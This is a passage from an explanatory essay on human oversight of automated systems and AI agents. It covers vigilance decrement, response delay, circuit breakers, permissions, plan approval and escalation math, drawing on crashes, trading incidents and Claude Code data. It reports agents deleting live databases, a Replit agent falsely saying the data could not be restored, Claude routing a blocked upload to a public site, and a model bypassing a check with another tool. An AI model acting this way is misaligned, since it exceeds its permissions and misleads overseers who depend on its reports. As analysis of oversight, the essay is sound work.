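Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time. Those who met it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5 per cent of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but the experiment can't separate the possible causes. The testers were busy with other work, like Parasuraman's participants, and each met only one dangerous command among many safe ones, a very rare target. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. Even early in a session, testers missed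 about five commands in six, so rest breaks alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose own database was at stake would probably check more carefully, though the experiment can't show how much more. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study also can't show whether a minority of people are reliably careful or everyone is occasionally careful.

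Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands each side stopped in the experiment, but not how many safe ones each side stopped by mistake. A fair comparison needs both numbers, because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The classifier clearly doesn't refuse everything in real use. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May included a refusal.

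Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its own product, which took effect a week later. Simon Willison, a software developer who has often warned about the security of coding agents, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. It would help if outsiders also repeated the test that produced the 13.6 per cent figure, although the gap between the testers and the classifier is too wide for a modest bias to explain.

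### Prompts and plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 prompts in 100 were harmless. The experiment is more worrying because its commands looked dangerous, yet late in a session testers refused only about 5 per cent of them. That is close to the 3 per cent of all prompts that ordinary users refuse. The two groups are different, but the comparison suggests that tired testers hardly distinguished dangerous commands from routine ones.

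Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently haven't stopped reading altogether. A plan is in ordinary language and describes something the user cares about. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan they liked.

Permission prompts give people much less to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the approval systems of many agents and found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Plans and previews of file changes give the user more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a script called setup.py. The prompt looks routine, but anyone who approves it allows whatever code the script contains, and reading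 the prompt more carefully wouldn't reveal that code. Some of the testers' failures may have had a similar cause, since the study recorded their decisions but not whether they understood what they were reading.

The same paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, and in 31, the prompts were uninformative. A few reports involved both. The paper argues that uninformative prompts lead users to stop reviewing, because people who face hundreds of prompts they can't judge eventually switch them off.

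Anthropic's records fit this account. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent of users allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect.

### When checking less is reasonable

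A person who stops reading prompts may be making a sensible choice. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how their colleagues used the word "complacency". *Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that the word serves to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor design may be at fault. They argued that a missed signal doesn't prove complacency, because people watching several things will miss some signals even if they divide their attention perfectly.

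Suppose a refund supervisor has good reason to look at the dashboard once every ten minutes, and a fault stays visible for two minutes. The supervisor will see only one fault in five. We can call this complacent only if we can show that they should have looked more often.

Whether it is worth reading every prompt from an agent carefully depends on how much damage a missed one could do. A developer who gives each prompt two seconds might catch 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, the same share as Anthropic's testers. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, spending 30 seconds on each prompt instead would take about 7.8 extra hours per 1,000 prompts and catch 0.864 more dangerous requests on average, assuming careful reading catches them all. Each additional catch takes about nine hours. If the developer's time is worth $50 an hour, careful reading is worth the money only when the average dangerous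 request would do more than about $450 of damage. Skimming is reasonable if the worst outcome is a lost scratch file, but not if the agent can delete the company's customer records.

Similar reasoning applies to how suspicious a reviewer should be. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, F the cost of refusing a safe request, and M the cost of approving a dangerous one. To keep the average cost as low as possible, the reviewer should refuse when the evidence is more than

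((1 − p) ÷ p) × (F ÷ M)

times as likely to come from a dangerous request as from a safe one. With one dangerous request in 1,000 and equal costs, the threshold is 999, so the reviewer should refuse only when the evidence is overwhelming. If a wrong approval costs 1,000 times as much as a wrong refusal, the threshold falls to about 1, and the reviewer should refuse as soon as the evidence favours danger at all. The strict criterion that people adopt when targets are rare is therefore right for small stakes and badly wrong for large ones.

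Varying the stakes and the system's reliability can show whether people skip checks for good reasons or because their attention has drifted. People with good reasons should check more as the stakes rise and start checking again when the system becomes less reliable, while people whose attention has drifted will do neither.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-induced Complacency in Multi-task Environments* compared people's monitoring with a calculated ideal for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The calculated ideal was the same however reliable the automation was. When the paper applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had incurred higher penalties for how they monitored. This is some evidence that they neglected the automation more than they should have, though it depends on the penalties the model assigned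 to looking and to missing something.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, offers a rough test of the first prediction. For six of the seven types of action it covered, developers in safety-critical fields reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. They may have had other safeguards, such as extensive testing before release, and people's reports of their own habits can be inaccurate. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers skip reviews mainly where little can go wrong.

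Ignorance of the risks doesn't explain it either. About two thirds of the developers were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking personal data or secrets, and 73 per cent knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Those who knew of one had about 2.8 times the odds of approving actions without close review (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8), after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing of incidents probably doesn't make people careless, since people who approve actions without close review may run into more incidents. But these findings offer little support for warning staff about the dangers as a way to improve reviews. Mackworth likewise failed to improve performance by urging people to concentrate.

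Neglect can also be reasonable for the person doing it even when it is unreasonable given the harm to others. A developer who skims saves time, but customers suffer much of the damage if the agent deletes their records. The $450 threshold makes sense only if somebody counts all the damage, including the damage to customers.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg died in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe because the operator overseeing the self-driving test car wasn't paying attention. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records and footage from a camera Uber had pointed at the operator.

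The operator's job was to watch the road and take over if the driving system failed. At 9:58 pm on 18 March, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established test route. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone near the bottom of the centre console, and had been looking down at it for long periods throughout the trip.

About six seconds before the crash, while the car was travelling at about 45 mph, the operator looked down again. In the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact, the driving system classified Herzberg first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It did not detect an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then its braking system could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard only to reduce a crash's severity, leaving that to the operator. The operator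 looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience as factors, and described the long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". The evidence fits that description better than a vigilance decrement, in which attention fades gradually, because the operator put the phone in place at the start of the trip and divided attention between the road and the show from then on. The car and the route had given the operator little to do, much like the steady automation in Parasuraman's experiment.

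Rational neglect is a poor defence here. Uber was testing an unfinished system on a public road and expected it to fail sometimes. A single failure could kill someone, so the operator should have watched almost continuously. But Moray and Inagaki's objection to blaming the operator still applies, because Uber had made this lapse more likely and more dangerous. It had removed the second operator who used to ride in each test car, and it rarely reviewed its recordings of operators. It also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, without fully replacing them.

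The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a site on human factors in accidents, finds this ranking highly surprising, because the agency accepted that people who monitor automation tend to lose attention. The criticism is persuasive as a guide to prevention, because if most people in the same seat would eventually look away, replacing the operator would do little to reduce the danger. The NTSB's own findings support this view, since most of them concern the company, its design choices and the state's weak rules for testing.

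After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving. Only the braking doesn't depend on an attentive person in the car. A camera can confirm that an operator's eyes are on the road, but the operator can still be slow to notice something they never expect to see. The stretch where Herzberg died had no recorded pedestrian deaths or injuries in the previous ten years.

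## When events move faster than people can respond

Even an Uber operator who was watching the road would have had only a few seconds to save Elaine Herzberg. The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. Firm braking stops a car from that speed in about 30 metres, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.4 seconds. To stop in time, the operator would have had to start braking within about 4.2 seconds of the detection.

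### The parts of a response

Response delay is the time from the start of a problem to the moment a correction takes effect. In that time, the overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and act. People can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until the harm becomes irreversible

Suppose the shop's bank lets it recall a refund within 30 minutes. The supervisor checks the dashboard every 20 minutes, then needs 8 minutes to work out what went wrong, 3 to get a manager's agreement and 2 to send the recall. These steps take 13 minutes, so the shop loses any mistaken refund that goes unnoticed for more than 17. If mistaken refunds happen at random times, the shop loses 15 per cent of them. Sending recalls instantly would cut this to 5 per cent, but checking the dashboard every 15 minutes instead would let the shop recover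 them all.

Chin and colleagues treat speed as part of a regulator's variety and call it temporal variety. A heating system that measured the temperature once a year would fail however powerful it was. Likewise, a supervisor who has the right response to every kind of claim still lacks control if the response comes too late.

Speeding up an AI system doesn't necessarily speed up the person working with it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes the two as running separate loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. In its hypothetical example, an AI tool recommends a new landing order to an air traffic controller after an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. If the controller can't understand the recommendation in time, or if it keeps changing, the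 tool's speed is of no use. The controller may then start to ignore the tool, or accept its recommendations without understanding them. The paper offers a way to look for such failures during design but doesn't measure how often they happen.

### What a delay costs

Some problems compound, as when one agent's mistake becomes the input for several others. If a problem doubles every 10 seconds, it will be 64 times its original size (2⁶) by the time a person responds after 60 seconds, but only about 1.4 times (2^0.5) if an automatic stop halts it after 5 seconds.

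When a problem keeps doubling, extra capacity is a poor substitute for speed. If it doubles every 10 seconds, a team that can handle the problem at 64 times its original size has 60 seconds to respond. A team with ten times that capacity has only about 33 seconds more (10 × log₂ 10 ≈ 33). Real problems eventually stop doubling, but many do their damage before then.

A late correction can also create a new error. Suppose a software fault makes the refund agents overpay by an average of $10 a claim. Each evening the supervisor adjusts the payments by the full error in the latest report. If the report covers that same day, one adjustment fixes the fault. If the reports are two days old, the supervisor keeps correcting errors that earlier adjustments have already removed, and the average error on successive days, in dollars, is

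+10, +10, +10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, +10, +30, +40

By the eleventh day the agents are overpaying by four times the original amount, and the swings keep growing. The supervisor could prevent this by tracking adjustments that haven't yet appeared in the reports. Correcting only a quarter of the reported error each evening would also work, but the error would take longer to disappear.

### Taking over from an automated car

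Researchers have measured human response delay most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves and then prompt the driver to take over. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had practised a takeover. They were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking away from the road.

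If the car in Tempe had given a warning as soon as it detected Herzberg, an average driver would therefore have had about a second and a half to spare. But these times measure how quickly people start to steer or brake, which a driver can do before understanding the situation. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

Understanding takes longer partly because some information, such as a car's speed, only becomes visible over time. In a 2017 laboratory study, Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the scene. Participants' memory of the other cars' positions stopped improving once the videos lasted about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgments of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

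Someone supervising an AI agent can stop it in a second, but they have to read its history to find out what it has already changed and whether stopping halfway will leave things worse.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the episode. It is a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

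Knight was installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held an unused program called Power Peg. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the missed server started running it. Years earlier, Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades, and without it Power Peg kept sending orders after a customer's order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

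Before any of this happened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails, starting at about 8:01 am, that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff did see a large position building up in one account.

They then had trouble working out what was happening. The account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where each one came from. The monitoring display didn't show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. They also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

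Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, but staff can do this quickly only if they have permission to disconnect first and look for the cause later.

The account also had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within a second. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some trading strategies run by another group.

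### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling when they dropped another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official report by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, traces the crash to one very large automated sale in an already nervous market. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the report's summary.

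At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts, then traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although there were few new buyers. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual orders with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken over five hours to sell.

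In the 15 seconds before 2:45:28, the price of the E-Mini dropped 1.7 per cent. The exchange's computers then paused trading in it for five seconds. The CFTC explained at a hearing soon afterwards that the pause is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to trade automatically once the price reaches a certain level. Each order can move the price enough to trigger the next. When the exchange's software detects that a cascade could push the price beyond a set amount, it pauses trading so that new orders can arrive.

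During the pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is collapsing, so the pause probably helped by letting orders accumulate and trading programs reset. The timing is consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, but a single episode can't prove it, because buyers might have returned anyway.

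Automatic pauses had a different effect on individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation, and many of these systems stopped at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some went back to trading by hand but couldn't keep up with almost ten times the usual volume, and a significant number of firms withdrew completely.

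So few buyers and sellers were left that some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the shares' earlier values. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop trading, but the market depended on some of them continuing.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects, classifies and shoots down missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery.

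The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at what their system had classified as a missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning the two men on board. The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would probably have saved the two men, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the target had been a missile.

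The crew had enough time in a minute to press a button, but little information to help them understand what they were seeing. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery. They hadn't loaded the codes for a second kind of identification signal. The system's criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have.

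Patriot operators' training didn't prepare them to doubt the system's classification of aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, found that tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that this information never reached operator training. Crews practised routines and learned to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley traces much of the problem to the design habit that Bainbridge had criticised, and adds that Patriot's designers paid little attention to whether operators could do the tasks left to them.

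Even an accurate classifier can be dangerous when real threats are rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one in every 20,000 flights, but those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units.

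The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, while accepting that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. Crews in Iraq used a procedure suited to such an attack, although ballistic missiles arrived less than once every three days on average. Commanders could reasonably have required more checks while attacks were rare and allowed faster, more automatic firing if they became frequent. Operators with more control also need better training, which was slow to arrive. A decade after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, still found that training didn't prepare operators for complex engagements.

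### Stops set in advance

Automatic stops let people decide calmly in advance and have a machine apply the decision quickly. A circuit breaker halts activity when a measurement passes a threshold. An interlock prevents an action unless a condition holds, as when a microwave oven won't run with its door open. A rate limit caps how much a system can do in a given time.

Rate limits help overseers by making the worst case easy to calculate. If the refund agents can pay out at most $2,000 a minute between them, and the supervisor needs 15 minutes to stop them, the shop can lose no more than $30,000. If it can afford to lose only $5,000, it has to cut the response delay to two and a half minutes or the limit to about $333 a minute. But a stricter limit delays refunds to honest customers on a busy day.

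The threshold for a circuit breaker involves a similar compromise. Suppose a monitor checks each agent once a minute and has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly stopping it at each check. A shop with one agent has a false stop about once a week, while a shop with 100 agents has about 14 a day. Staff may then raise the threshold, switch the monitor off, or restart agents without checking why they stopped. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it made its software hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency. In the Tempe crash, that delay used up most of the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

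A fixed rule can also fail to catch an event its designers didn't expect. Knight had a control that blocked orders at prices too far from the market's, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212 that caused the loss. Even if it had, many of the unwanted trades were at ordinary prices, and the problem was how many there were. The breakers that could halt the whole US stock market never triggered during the Flash Crash. At the refund desk, a breaker triggered by sudden surges in payments won't stop an agent that overpays every customer by 2 per cent.

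Designers can revise a rule after it fails. In the months after the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced a five-minute trading pause for any of several hundred major shares whose price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. They later lowered the thresholds for the market-wide breakers, which now stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent. These breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed the halts, concluded that they had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

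An automatic stop solves the problem of response delay only if the system has a safe state, a condition in which waiting for a person does little harm. Whether stopping is safer than continuing depends on the system. A paused market can wait 15 minutes, but robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco to wait for answers blocked emergency vehicles. When the autopilot disconnected on Air France flight 447, the aircraft still needed someone to fly it.

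### AI agents and cyberattacks

AI agents can now do serious damage in less time than it takes to read an alert. In April 2026, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, reported that a coding agent had deleted the firm's live database and backups in nine seconds with a single command to its hosting provider. The provider later recovered the data, but PocketOS's customers had already lost access to their bookings.

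In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. If he had believed it, he would have lost the data permanently. When overseers depend on the agent's account of what happened, a false report can slow every later step of the response.

A stop button would have been little help in either case, because the damage was complete before anyone could have understood what was happening. Experienced Claude Code users rely on interrupting the agent, which works when it goes wrong over several minutes. To protect against a single destructive command, the company has to withhold the permission beforehand or keep backups the agent can't reach.

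Attackers can also move faster than people can respond. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each campaign. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first computer they entered to another, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. An analyst who opens an alert after 10 minutes and investigates for 15 would finish shortly before the average intruder spread, but long after the fastest had.

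Security software can cut a suspicious computer off from the network within seconds and leave an analyst to decide whether to reconnect it. If the computer is an office laptop and the alarm was false, somebody may lose an hour's work. Disconnecting a hospital's records server by mistake could endanger patients, so a hospital might want a person to decide whether to disconnect it, even though the delay could give an intruder more time.

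Fast defences can themselves cause damage faster than people can react. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the software its customers use to detect attacks. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, according to Microsoft, and people had to repair many of them by hand. Sending the update to a small group of computers first would have given the company time to notice the fault, though other customers would have waited a little longer for the new protection.

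### Supervising from Earth

Better displays and training can shorten most delays, but they can't shorten the time a radio signal takes to travel. A message between Earth and Mars takes up to 20 minutes each way. Mission control could therefore learn of a problem 20 minutes after it began, and its reply would take another 20 minutes to arrive. In those 40 minutes, a problem that doubled every 10 minutes would grow to 16 times its original size, even if mission control replied instantly.

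When NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in February 2021, the descent took about seven minutes, and radio signals took about eleven to reach Earth. By the time controllers learned that the rover had entered the atmosphere, it was already on the ground. Engineers had exercised their control years earlier, when they decided how the spacecraft would respond to its sensor readings.

A crewed mission needs more than a landing sequence, because things go wrong that nobody planned for. In *Extreme Problem Solving*, McTigue, Parisi and colleagues counted 362 anomalies across the 11 crewed Apollo missions. When something fails on the International Space Station today, over 80 experts on the ground, with a combined 600 years of console experience, are ready to respond. They often have data the astronauts can't see, and they train astronauts to follow their instructions exactly. On the way to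 Mars, a crew of about four would have to do much of this work themselves.

McTigue and colleagues imagine the Apollo 13 accident with the communication delay of a Mars mission. In 1970, mission control began working on the problem within minutes and sent the instructions that saved the crew. With the delay, the astronauts would have had to handle the first 40 minutes alone. Even stabilizing the spacecraft and heading home would not have been enough if home was months away and no supplies could reach them. A robotic probe can often switch off everything inessential and wait for instructions, but a human crew can wait only as long as its air, water and food last.

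McTigue and colleagues want to give crews more of mission control's data, on-demand training, and software that helps diagnose problems. They doubted that AI could replace mission control, because people were better at solving unfamiliar problems than the technology of the time. Today's AI agents are far more capable, so a Mars crew could probably hand them much more of the diagnosis. The astronauts would then be the only people close enough to supervise the agents in an emergency, but they would depend on those agents for expertise that four people can't have.

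Experts on Earth could still help with slower problems. A leak that would take ten hours to become dangerous leaves time for up to 15 exchanges of messages, but half an hour is too short for even one.

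## Limiting what reaches the overseer

People can't always respond faster or concentrate for longer, so designers also try to give them less to respond to. Designers can keep the AI system out of difficult situations, make its mistakes easy to undo, forbid some actions, or have it ask for help only when it is unsure. All of these measures help only if the cases they keep from the overseer didn't need a person.

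### Keeping the system where it works

An operating limit restricts where, when or on what a system may work. Manheim and Homewood point out that pilots, for example, may use automatic flight guidance only at specified altitudes and speeds and in specified weather. In Ashby's terms, such a limit reduces the variety of disturbances instead of adding responses. The shop could let its agents handle only claims under $200 for goods sold in its own country, so that customs charges never cause errors.

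Someone still has to settle the excluded claims. If the limit excludes 100 of the day's 1,000 claims and the supervisor settles 20 an hour, those claims will take five hours.

A limit also works only if something detects when the system has reached it. The shop can easily check a customer's country, but its form has no field for recording that a customer has died. Manheim and Homewood note that control theory assumes a known system and enough feedback about it, so designers can't set adequate limits if the context keeps changing. Reaching a limit can itself be dangerous, as when the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected just as the aircraft became hard to fly.

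Software developers can confine an agent to a sandbox, an environment from which it can't reach other files or the internet unless someone has allowed it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because people have to configure each new capability.

### Making actions easy to undo

Staging splits an action into a preparatory step with no outside effect and a final step that takes effect, with time for review in between. For example, the refund agents could put their payments in a queue that goes to the bank every evening. A supervisor who found a mistaken payment before then could delete it without recalling any money, though honest customers would wait a few hours longer for their refunds.

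Coding agents often work this way already. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro who started an agent at 10 pm and found three proposed code changes the next morning. The engineer could sleep while the agent worked because a proposed change does nothing until someone accepts it.

Most agent actions seem reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8 per cent, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. But Claude itself made these judgments, one action at a time, and a long task contains many actions. If each action independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, about 55 per cent of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action.

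The order in which an agent takes steps also matters. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 AI models on tasks that sometimes contained a reason to stop. In one task, the instructions for rebooking a flight contradicted each other, and seven models cancelled the existing flight before pointing this out. A booking system could prevent this by requiring the agent to reserve a new seat before giving up the old one.

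People may be less careful when they know they can undo something. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Five had accepted an agent's plan without fully understanding it, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect it later. One of them skipped a section of a plan that would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

### Permissions and prohibitions

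Users of Claude Code can choose how much it does without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a rule blocking an action applies in every mode, including one that otherwise skips permission checks. But auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, ignores any permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

The companies in Vorwerck's article have added rules of their own. Nuro's engineers block commands that delete a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. The Garner manager described compiling lists of approved commands as tedious, partly because Claude Code kept rejecting commands that were joined together.

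A prohibition covers an action that somebody thought of, but an agent can often get the same result another way. When Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier stopped this attempt, which a rule about the internal drive would not have covered. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a model got around a required check by using a different tool.

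People must also be able to withdraw permission once work has begun. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a consent screen at the start is not enough, and that something must be able to stop the agent's next action partway through a task.

### Approving plans

One plan can replace dozens of approval prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of prompts, so people seem to scrutinise plans more. But a user who approves a sensible plan may also start a long stretch of unattended work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes one way of accepting a plan that switches the agent to auto mode and another that has the user review each edit.

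Six of the ten people Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let them through. One spent under five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Even careful readers can miss a fact that isn't in the plan. In one case, an agent proposed a connection that a network restriction blocked, but the restriction appeared only deep in another team's documentation.

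Felder and colleagues built a tool that separates a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests of success so that a reviewer can challenge each one. Sixteen developers compared it with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the new tool, they commented more on what the software should do and how to verify it, and felt more in control. They also took longer, which uses up some of the time plan approval is meant to save.

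An agent may not follow a plan even after an overseer has reviewed it carefully. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by coding agents, which found that agents frequently departed from their plans and that a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Yet Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers treating a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. These developers would need a second review, comparing the finished work with the plan, to find out whether the agent had followed it.

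### When to ask a person

Escalation passes a case to a person when a rule or uncertainty estimate requires it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) lists uncertainty, novelty, high stakes and signs of drift as triggers that people can set before the agent starts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends choosing where to require human decisions based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing those requirements as agents prove reliable.

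For a single case, the decision comes down to comparing two costs. Let p be the probability that the agent is wrong, L the loss from a wrong decision, and c the cost of asking, including the person's time and the customer's wait. If the person is always right, asking avoids an expected loss of p × L, so the agent should ask when

p × L > c

A supervisor who earns $40 an hour and settles 20 claims an hour costs $2 a claim. If a wrong decision costs $100 and we ignore the customer's wait, the agent should ask the supervisor whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2 per cent. For a $1,000 mistake the threshold is 0.2 per cent, and for a $20 mistake it is 10 per cent. If the agent used the same threshold for every claim, it would ask too often about small sums and too rarely about large ones.

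The supervisor makes mistakes too. If q is the probability that the person gets the case wrong, the agent should ask when

(p − q) × L > c

With q at 2 per cent, the threshold for a $100 mistake rises from 2 to 4 per cent.

People also get tired as they answer more requests, so each question can make their other answers less reliable. Suppose the agents handle 1,000 claims a day, each with $100 at stake. They have a 1 per cent chance of error on each of 900 claims, 10 per cent on each of 60, and 30 per cent on each of 40. Asking about any of the 900 loses money, because each question costs $2 and avoids an expected loss of $1. The shop could send the supervisor the other 100 claims or only the 40 most doubtful.

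If the supervisor's average error rate for the day is 2 per cent plus 0.1 percentage points for each request, it is 6 per cent with 40 requests and 12 per cent with 100. The table shows how much the shop saves each day after paying for the supervisor's time.

| | Send all 100 | Send only the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor never errs** | $1,600 | $1,120 |
| **Supervisor always errs on 2 per cent** | $1,400 | $1,040 |
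| **Supervisor errs more with each request** | $400 | $880 |

If the supervisor doesn't tire, the shop should send all 100 claims. If the supervisor does tire, the extra 60 claims cut the saving by more than half, because the tired supervisor does worse than the agents on those 60 and makes twice as many mistakes on the 40 claims that most need a person.

If n requests are already going to the supervisor and one more raises the average error rate by d, the rule becomes

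(p − q) × L > c + n × d × L

The last term is the expected loss from one more request making the other answers worse. With 40 requests, this loss is 40 × 0.001 × $100 = $4, and the agents should ask about another claim only if their chance of error is above about 12 per cent.

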